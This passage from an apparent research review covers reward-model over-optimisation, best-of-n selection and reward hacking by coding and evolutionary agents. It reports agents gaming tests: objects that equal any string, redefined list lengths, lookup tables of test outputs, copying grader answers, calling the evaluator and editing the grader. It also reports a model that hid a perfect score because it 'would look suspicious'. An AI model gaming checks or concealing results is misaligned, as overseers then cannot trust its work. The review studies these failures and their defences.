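They also tested reinforcement learning against the same proxies. The gold score then followed a different formula, R = d(α − β log d), and reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. Divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, though, because training can change a model in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either score.

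When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods produced similar curves. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the scores at first but reached a higher gold score before declining. At a given proxy score, the more sophisticated method did not clearly exploit the reward model more. However, it can keep raising the proxy score after drawing more samples has become impractical, and it does its search once, during training, while best-of-n has to draw n answers to every question.

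### When more samples are harmless

Suppose the proxy score is the true quality of an answer plus an error that is independent of quality. Whether a large search is harmful then depends on how often very large errors occur.

If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the quality of the selected answer is a fixed fraction of its proxy score, equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance. When the variances are equal, half of the score comes from quality and half from error. The best of 1,000 answers is then about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, compared with 3.2 for a perfect proxy. With 60,000 answers, the figures rise to 3.0 and 4.3, so drawing more samples still improves quality despite the error.

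When errors have a *heavy tail*, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors are not very rare. For example, the error might exceed 1 point in one answer in 100, 10 points in one in 10,000, and 100 points in one in a million, while quality is still normal with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Samples | Highest quality among them, on average | Typical largest error among them |
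|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 100 |

The highest-scoring of ten samples is usually a good answer, but the highest-scoring of a million is almost always the one the reward model overrates most. Its quality is close to average, so the extra search undoes the benefit of the smaller search.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail, selecting for ever higher scores raises quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy enough tail compared with quality, the selected answers end up no better than the model's ordinary ones.

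They also show that limiting the divergence doesn't solve the problem. In the example above, one answer in 100 million has an error above 1,000 points. If a model produced such answers once per 1,000 tries, its average score would rise by at least about one point, at a divergence of about 0.01. If it instead produced answers with errors above a million points once per million tries, its average score would rise by at least as much, at a divergence of about 0.00002. A model can therefore get a very high average score while remaining almost identical to the original.

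Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also ran a more sophisticated, gradient-guided search for text that Starling scored highly. The best text it found scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would produce it about once in 10^582 tries, too rarely for ordinary sampling to find. But Kwa and colleagues calculate that making the chat model produce this text 1% of the time would raise the average score far less than selecting ordinary high-scoring answers at the same divergence from the original chat model.

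### Errors that favour bad answers

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiment should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the scores fell because the errors were not independent of quality. With independent errors, selection may fail to improve answers, but it can't make them worse than average. That can happen only if the answers that the reward model overrates most are bad ones.

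If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and selection will then favour answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues expect failures like this, outside the range of the training data, to be the main reason for the decline.

A proxy can fail this way even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores answers perfectly unless their quality is between -1 and 1, where its scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 is then much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a lucky error than from an answer of quality 6. Kwa and colleagues say that the quality of the selected answers approaches 0 as the score rises, but it should approach 1, because the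 best mediocre answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Either way, taking more samples cannot raise quality past a fixed limit. If the errors affected only bad answers, selection would eventually favour bad answers.

### The turning point in newer experiments

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall with newer models and with answers that a program can check. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) tested language models with 2 to 7 billion weights on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. Accuracy typically rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

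The decline can start early. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) used a recent reward model with eight billion weights to choose answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy peaked and then declined within 48 samples. The paper's own method, which uses gradients to refine answers over several steps, kept improving with more computing time. Here the more sophisticated optimiser exploited the reward model less. The paper suggests this is because its search is more constrained and less likely to reach the extreme scores where errors dominate.

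Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, for best-of-n and related methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the good answers are those with proxy scores in the top 10% but not the top 0.1%, plus those in the top 0.001%. Best-of-50 picks a good answer 95% of the time, best-of-5,000 about 6% of the time, and best-of-a-million almost always, so the curve has two turning points. The theorem does hold if the average true reward at a given proxy score changes direction at most once as the score rises. That may be a reasonable assumption for averages over many questions, but the example shows that it can fail for a single question.

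Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions, and trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, the true reward showed the usual rise and fall as n grew. In others, the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

### How many samples the training data can support

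Gao and colleagues couldn't find as clean a law for the number of human comparisons as for the size of the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the quality of answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain from any selection method is at most

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

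where K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The first limit comes from the amount of selection and the second from the amount of information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds the second limit, further selection can't raise the maximum gain, and with an imperfect proxy it may reduce the actual one.

The divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, so the two limits meet when n is proportional to M, the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues can guarantee a gain of the same order only up to a limit based on the square root of M. In their model, the number of samples worth drawing therefore grows at a rate between √M and M.

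Experiments testing the law used a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. As the number of comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with the smallest proxy grew almost linearly with √(log M). This fit explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't separate the two. The evidence for the square root is stronger for the larger proxies. Under either version, extra data brings quickly diminishing returns, because multiplying the comparisons by 500 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

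### Hedging the choice

The simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm estimates where the peak is from a set of answers that have both proxy and true scores. The true scores can come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every answer, and the algorithm needs them only once.

Another option, soft best-of-n, draws many answers but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. It picks each answer with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and λ is 1, it picks them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Setting λ to 0 makes the choice random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for only the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward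 than ordinary best-of-n. Fifty samples have a 92% chance of including at least one answer from that 5%, so a small faulty region can spoil most choices.

Hsu and colleagues found that a more conservative rule avoided the decline, but its results soon stopped improving. Their method adjusts to each question, becoming less conservative when high scores are rare and more conservative when many answers score close to the maximum. (They call the second case heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues use the term differently.) It did better than either fixed approach, but estimating the shape of the tail is unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) likewise presents a variant that eliminates reward hacking in theory but may be too conservative in practice.

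Developers can also cap the reward model's scores. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested this with ARGS, a method that uses a reward model to guide each word or word fragment as the language model writes. With strong guidance and no cap, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the alternative fell below 40%. A tight cap prevented this. Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can cause problems when the true values really are large. For example, capped rewards would give a stock-trading program no incentive to avoid huge losses.

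In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine several reward models and calibrate the weight of each. They report that this makes selection more robust.

### Finding the errors before the search does

All these methods work around the reward model's errors. Correcting the errors is harder, because people usually check ordinary answers and the most harmful errors may be in rare ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which a judge overrates a small set of bad answers. Suppose 100 such answers together make up one in 1,000 of the model's outputs. The paper's bounds imply that even after people label 70,000 ordinary outputs, enough errors would probably remain that strong optimisation would make at least a tenth of the outputs bad.

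Envelope sampling chooses which answers people should label. It first optimises the model against the current judge, then samples from the optimised model with extra weight on its rarer outputs. About 1,500 labels would then have at least a 95% chance of covering all 100 bad answers. In effect, developers run the exploit search themselves before training the final model. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), this reduced reward hacking, while the same correction based on ordinary outputs did not. The method assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which developers usually can't verify.

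### Quantilisers

An older proposal limits the harm without identifying any errors. *New paper* (2015), a post from the AI safety research institute MIRI, summarises Jessica Taylor's work on *quantilisers*. A quantiliser ranks possible actions by expected score and picks at random from a top share, such as the top 1%. The share is measured under a base distribution, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action.

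Taylor proves that a quantiliser using the top 10% has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution, and one using the top 1% at most 100 times. This is because choosing at random from the top 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The bound holds for any cost that is never negative, even if nobody knows which actions are costly. Among all methods with the same guarantee, quantilising achieves the highest expected score.

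Best-of-100 has the same worst-case limit as a quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1% of answers, because neither makes any answer more than 100 times as likely. But suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits the reward model and scores higher than any honest answer. Best-of-10,000 picks an exploit 63% of the time, and best-of-a-million almost always does. The quantiliser picks an exploit only 1% of the time, however many answers it draws, because extra samples only help it locate the top 1% more accurately.

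A 1% risk adds up if the system answers many questions, and Taylor shows that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If one in 50 answers drawn from it were an exploit with a top score, exploits would fill the top 1%, and the quantiliser would pick one every time.

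## Weak and strong models sampled against imperfect tests

Best-of-n sampling always returns its top-scoring answer, even if every candidate is bad. When a program can check answers, a search can instead keep sampling until one passes. Programmers often have unit tests for this, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result.

A weak model with a large search budget might do the work of a strong one. But most tests miss some errors, so the search may return a *false pass*, a wrong answer that the test accepts.

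### Five cheap attempts against one expensive one

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues let language models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, which uses each project's own tests to check fixes for real software issues. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

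The weaker model could also be the better buy. With the same agent software around each model, the costs were:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

A DeepSeek attempt cost about 4% as much as a Claude attempt but was 60% as likely to succeed.

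More attempts helped less when the weak model had almost no chance of solving a problem. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% solved with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, while eight Pythia models solved none. With equal computation, Llama-3-8B solved more problems than Llama-3-70B on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming.

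These models and prices are long out of date. Agents that run the tests, read the errors and revise their code have also replaced independent sampling, which makes the search feedback-guided. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses a pilot run to predict how best to allocate a budget when the checker makes mistakes.

Checker errors already affected the 2024 results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In the competitive programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution listed as correct. A false rejection usually only adds attempts, but a false pass ends the search with a wrong answer.

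One of the school mathematics problems had a wrong reference answer. Llama-3-70B never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so it was scored as failing the problem. The 8-billion-parameter model gave it at least three times and was scored as solving the problem.

### The share of accepted answers that are wrong

Suppose each attempt at a task produces a correct solution with probability t and an incorrect solution that passes the test with probability f. The test rejects all other answers, and the search stops at the first accepted answer.

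For the search to stop at try k, the first k − 1 tries must all fail the test, which happens with probability (1 − t − f)^(k−1). Try k must then be either a correct solution or a false pass. The chance of stopping there with a wrong answer is (1 − t − f)^(k−1) × f, and the chance of stopping there with a right one is (1 − t − f)^(k−1) × t. The first factor is the same in both, so whenever the search stops, the probability that its answer is wrong is

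f/(t + f).

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula. A larger budget makes the search more likely to find an answer that passes, but it doesn't make that answer more trustworthy.

Compare a weak model with t = f = 0.02 and a strong one with t = 0.6 and f = 0.01:

| | Search ends with a right answer | Search ends with a wrong answer | No answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, 1 try | 2% | 2% | 96% |
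| Weak model, 100 tries | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Strong model, 1 try | 60% | 1% | 39% |
| Strong model, 5 tries | 97% | 2% | 1% |

The weak model can never be right more than half the time, so the strong model does better with a single try, however many tries the weak model gets. In general, this happens whenever the strong model's t is higher than the weak model's t/(t + f).

A second test that caught 99% of the weak model's false passes would change the result. f would fall to 0.0002, and only 1% of accepted answers would be wrong. With 300 tries, the weak model would then be right almost 99% of the time. Volume can therefore replace skill when the checker is nearly perfect, as a mathematical proof checker is.

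### False passes in programming benchmarks

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured false passes on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. They accepted or rejected solutions using the original tests, then ran the accepted ones through much larger test sets. For most models, they had 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem and at least 50 at each MBPP problem.

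The share of false passes among a model's accepted solutions fell roughly linearly as its single-try accuracy rose. Several models could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* replicates the link between accuracy and false passes on larger versions of both benchmarks and on a third, CodeContests.

For a single task, the wrong share stays constant. Across a mixture of tasks it gets worse with more tries, because the search solves the easy tasks first and spends its later tries on the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the language model solves them on 87% of tries, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them on only 13%. The test accepts every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These numbers give:

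| Try | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Share of answers accepted on this try that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | over 99% | 62% |

After one try, the search has a right answer to 56% of the tasks and a wrong answer to 11%. With unlimited tries, these figures rise to 72% and 28%.

Whether the extra tries are worthwhile depends on how harmful a false pass is. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the search should stop after two tries, because an answer accepted on the third is more likely to be wrong than right. If it does twice as much harm, the search should stop after one try, and if it does ten times as much, the search shouldn't start. These limits apply even if extra tries use no resources.

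Stroebl and colleagues found that when the penalty for a false pass was four times the value of a correct answer, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show. Across other settings it was often below ten. However, false passes rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama-3.1-70B, which made many more tries worthwhile when the penalty was small. If there is no penalty, more tries never make the result worse.

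Some of these false passes may be reasonable readings of an unclear task. For example, some solutions failed the larger tests because they raised an error for an empty list instead of returning one. Stroebl and colleagues expect such cases to affect weak and strong models similarly but did not test this.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Automatic checkers in mathematics usually compare only the final answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read the reasoning behind answers that the checker had marked correct. They tested general Llama models and specialised Qwen mathematics models, using several search methods.

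Sampling more solutions usually raised both the automatic score and the score that people gave after reading the reasoning, but the gap between the two remained. Harder problems had a larger share of flawed solutions. On the AIME contest problems, a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters produced a smaller share of flawed solutions than the general Llama model with 70 billion, so skill at the particular task seems to matter more than size.

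This evidence is limited because the AIME set had only 90 problems and Wang and colleagues did not test newer models that reason at length before answering. The annotators also counted missing steps as flaws, although a solution with missing steps may be badly explained rather than wrong.

The problem was worst when a question counted as solved if any one of many answers was correct. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so even 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. The same effect probably explains part of a result from Brown and colleagues, in which a model with only 160 million weights went from solving 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems to 57% with 10,000 attempts. They checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found over 90% of it sound, but those answers came from the much stronger Llama-3-8B on easier problems.

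### More capable agents under flawed rewards

In the experiments described so far, the weaker models produced more exploits, but other experiments have found the reverse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used reinforcement learning to train agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations.

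More capable agents did worse on the true objective with five of the nine rewards, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. For example, one agent controlled some of the cars on and around a motorway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the reward was high average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars onto the motorway smoothly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so those cars never arrived, but the more numerous cars on the motorway could keep moving fast.

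The opposite results of Pan and colleagues and of Stroebl and colleagues are compatible because the systems they studied were optimising for different things. A language model sampled on a programming problem generates attempts to solve it, and a more skilled model succeeds more often. The traffic agent in Pan and colleagues' work learned only from the reward, so it used extra skill to raise the reward. In the reward model experiments of Gao and colleagues, only the selection step optimised for the score, and the larger language model did not exploit the reward model noticeably more than the smaller one.

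The evidence from the simulators is also mixed. In Riverraid, the reward was for surviving without shooting, and larger networks also did better on the true score, though some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start, where it could survive forever. In the blood sugar simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the chosen true objective was to minimise cost. In the traffic simulator, holding a car still takes very little skill, so a small neural network might also find that exploit if it had enough tries, but the experiments did not test this.

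### Tests that only cheating can pass

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell a false pass from a correct solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that correct solutions fail. The "one-off" version changes one expected result so that, for example, a function that should return 2 has to return 3. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so the same call has to return both 2 and 3.

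The models were told to follow the instructions and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. In the formula, t is zero and every accepted answer is a false pass, so the pass rate directly measures how often a model cheats.

On 349 tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting versions, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of 103 shorter, self-contained programming problems. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

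Allowing up to ten submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks only from 33% to 38%. Ten independent tries with a 33% chance each would have reached 98%, so these tries were far from independent. A model with only one submission could also run the tests before submitting, so it had already done some searching.

Instructions mattered much more. On the conflicting versions of the shorter problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest wording to 1% under the strictest, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On the software tasks, letting models stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

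### Exploits when an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer tasks, such as searching a large log file or speeding up a program. The models could complete these tasks honestly or take shortcuts. In one case, o3 noticed a folder belonging to the grading software and copied the answers from it. Those answers were correct, so an exploit in this benchmark isn't always a false pass.

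Each task also had a harder version, which needed more honest work but left the shortcuts equally easy. Six of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
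| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Capability alone doesn't explain these rates. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 exploited them often. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero started from the same base model, and R1-Zero learned almost entirely through reinforcement learning. Comparing the two suggests that this kind of training encourages exploits, but their later training also differed in other ways.

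All 13 models in Thaman's study exploited the harder tasks more often, though for the models with the lowest rates the increase could be chance. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, found more cheating on tasks that had originally been easier. The designs probably explain the difference. Thaman made only the honest solution harder. Zhong and colleagues used impossible tasks, which have no honest solution to make harder, and more complicated code makes cheating harder too.

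### Accidental and deliberate false passes

Much of the apparent conflict over whether weak or strong models exploit more comes from counting two kinds of false pass together. In an accidental false pass, the program attempts the task but has an error that the tests don't catch. Stroebl and colleagues describe a function that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers. Another program dropped duplicates when sorting a list of number words.

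In a deliberate false pass, the model writes code to exploit the test. One impossible task required a value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 wrote an object that compares as equal to any text. For another impossible task, o3 wrote a comparison whose result changes after its first use. A model can write such code only if it understands how the test works.

More skilled models produce fewer accidental false passes because they make fewer mistakes. They can also produce false passes deliberately, though training and instructions strongly affect whether they do. A large search budget helps a weak model mainly to find accidental false passes, which it can produce without reading the test. Small models in the bug-hunting experiments made similar mistakes when they flagged repaired code as vulnerable, although those mistakes created extra work for whoever had to check the reports.

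Cheating can be difficult to distinguish from misunderstanding. In one impossible task, the instructions asked for a database program to stop using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the program to prefer one of them. Claude Opus 4.1 did what the test required and explained this as compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. The Claude models they used as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the shorter problems but only 42–65% on the software tasks.

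The two kinds also need different defences. Hiding the tests reduced cheating on the impossible software tasks to nearly zero, but it wouldn't have prevented the mistake with decimals, which more thorough tests would have caught. Limiting access works better for shortcuts like the grading folder. When Thaman restricted which files the models could read, protected the grading code and checked each step, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of completed tasks barely changed.

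### When the search selects the exploit

Both kinds of false pass appear in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which had coding agents build 30 complete programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the instructions required.

Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Most of the failures looked accidental. In one database program, each command worked alone but failed when a query combined it with others. The program passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, but for weaker models much of it may be poor programming.

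More search didn't reliably close the gap. In several settings, the worst gaps grew as the agents repeatedly revised their programs. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 percentage points but increased it by 25 points on a compiler task.

Deliberate exploits were rare, but the search could still select one. In one search, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the search, an agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting "compiler" just looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it for its higher visible score.

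Finding that exploit required understanding the tests, but the search could keep it just by comparing two numbers. A low exploit rate is therefore less reassuring when the search is large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited 1.8% of Thaman's harder tasks. If each attempt independently had a 1.8% chance of producing an exploit, 100 attempts would have an 84% chance of producing at least one. A search that stops at the first passing answer would usually return an honest one, because honest answers are much more common, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring answer would return the exploit whenever it scored better than the rest.

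## Evolution and reinforcement learning built on language models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and similar systems run searches like the one that selected the stored table of compiler outputs, but for hundreds or thousands of rounds. They follow the same evolutionary loop Sims used, but the mutations come from a language model, which can program. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that it produces more of whatever scored well.

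### A language model as the source of mutations

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that returns scores. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop that such systems share:

1. Pick one or more stored programs as parents, favouring high scorers.
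2. Put the parents' code, the problem and some instructions into a prompt.
3. Ask the language model for an improved version.
4. Run the new program and score it.
5. Store the program with its score and go back to step 1.

Most random edits to a program break it, while a language model's edits usually make some sense. As this would suggest, some systems that use language models to make the edits need far fewer evaluations than classical evolution. *The Little Scientist* (2026) gives figures for two systems, FunSearch and ShinkaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve runs that last several days. Ishibashi and colleagues compared their own system, Vesper, with OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve.

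| Search | Candidates scored |
|---|---|
| Sims's virtual creatures, one run | 12,000–30,000 |
| FunSearch, one mathematical construction | 2,000,000 |
| AlphaEvolve, one long run | tens of thousands |
| OpenEvolve, packing circles | about 1,500–1,700 |
| Vesper, packing circles | about 90–740 |
| ShinkaEvolve, some tasks | as few as 150 |

The systems that generated fewer candidates put more work into each one. FunSearch's two million programs cost $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent each. Vesper spent up to $1.16 per program with its stronger model.

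The counts also leave out some of the searching. Vesper's agents run and debug a program several times before submitting it. AlphaEvolve's candidates are often search programs, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model designs a search strategy that a computer can run efficiently on a large scale. A single "evaluation" may therefore contain a huge number of simple tries.

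On circle packing, working carefully on fewer programs beat scoring more of them. The task is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With the same model and the same 40 million tokens, OpenEvolve scored 1,510 programs and reached 2.541, while Vesper scored 452 and reached 2.636, slightly above the best human result of 2.634. OpenEvolve asks for each program in a single reply, so the model can't test it before submitting it. When Ishibashi and colleagues gave OpenEvolve a cheaper model and the same dollar budget as Vesper, it scored 4,239 programs but reached only 2.502. The main comparison used one task and two runs per setting, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

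Partial credit still matters when a language model writes the candidates. One mathematician in Bäuerle and colleagues' study wanted AlphaEvolve to slice a set of edges with as few flat cuts as possible. AlphaEvolve stalled because the score did not show whether a new idea was nearly right. The mathematician considered giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but worried that solving 99% of the problem might be nothing like solving all of it. The team suggested a large penalty for missed edges, so that the search could move through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

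### Exploits written in code

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Exploits were a frequent problem. In one case, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and redefined its length. This takes a few lines of Python, and an evaluator that checks the length then gets whatever number the code specifies. If the score were the number of points in a list, a list of ten points could score a million.

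AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function, but this exploit works without changing it. Random edits would almost never produce a working list type with a false length. A language model has been trained on a great deal of Python, so it produces such tricks far more often.

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) found another exploit in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, in a task about moving data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The score was 1/(1 + cost in dollars). Some of the programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote looked through the running functions for names such as "eval", "sim" and "runner", then tried to use those functions to score several solutions and return the best. The exploit was itself a small search, and it would be useless in real scheduling, where there is no evaluator to call.

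Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, which means a cost of $99. The exploits typically scored above 0.015, a cost of less than about $66, so Sakarvadia and colleagues discarded every program above that threshold. Such a threshold would also discard a real breakthrough, and it misses any exploit that scores below it.

A capable model may lower its score on purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, but submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

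In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved the software around a language model, including its instructions, tools and control code. The resulting agents had to fill in missing code in real software projects so that it passed the project's tests and blocked a known attack. In one variant of the search, the model proposing changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any change that didn't lower the share of answers that worked. The final agent met both requirements on all 30 tasks, compared with 46.7% for the original set-up.

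The code was not secure. The grader tried one known attack per task, so an answer could presumably block that attack without fixing the underlying flaw. The agents hadn't tampered with the grader, because Yu and colleagues ran them in isolated containers and restored the scoring files after every change. When the researchers removed these protections, the agent edited the grader and scored 100% on everything.

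Yu and colleagues also saw a milder exploit with DGM, an existing method. Some of its agents treated every bug as a type common in the 30 tasks, such as reading past the end of a buffer while decoding text. DGM raised the security score by 20 percentage points on those tasks but did not raise it on 30 others with unfamiliar kinds of crash. Their own method raised the score by 36.6 points on the original tasks and by 20 on the unfamiliar ones.

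### How one exploit takes over a population

In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, some exploits on the circle task scored more than ten billion, though no valid packing can score above 2.88. The total area of the 26 circles can't exceed that of the unit square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when the circles are equal, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π). Once such an exploit enters the population, no program that produces a valid packing can outscore it.

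Vesper and OpenEvolve both used five separate populations, called islands, with up to five programs each. With probability 0.7, a new program's parent came from the top 20% of its island, which is a single program when the island is full. An exploit ranked first would therefore be the parent of about 70% of the island's new programs. After every 50 candidates, each island copied its best programs to its neighbours in a ring.

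Suppose that every descendant of an exploit keeps the exploit and outscores all honest programs. Of the next 50 candidates, about ten belong to the exploit's island and seven of those descend from it, enough to fill the island's five places. Separate islands normally protect variety, but here they only delay the exploit's spread. If islands copy in both directions, it reaches every island after two exchanges and could fill the entire population within about 150 candidates. Vesper's runs with the stronger model scored about 340 to 740 candidates on average, depending on the settings.

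The prompts can add to the problem because they include earlier programs, which the model tends to imitate. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that candidates became more alike as runs went on, and that the scores of the first 15 often predicted the final result. They therefore used part of the budget for independent attempts and started the evolutionary search from the best of these. This usually worked better than using the whole budget for either method alone, and it raised the scores of three established systems by 2–21%. But if an independent attempt found an exploit and scored highest, the evolutionary search would start from that exploit.

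### Reviewing candidates before selection

Vesper can use a second agent to review each program after it is scored. The reviewer judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator, and programs that fail the review can't become parents.

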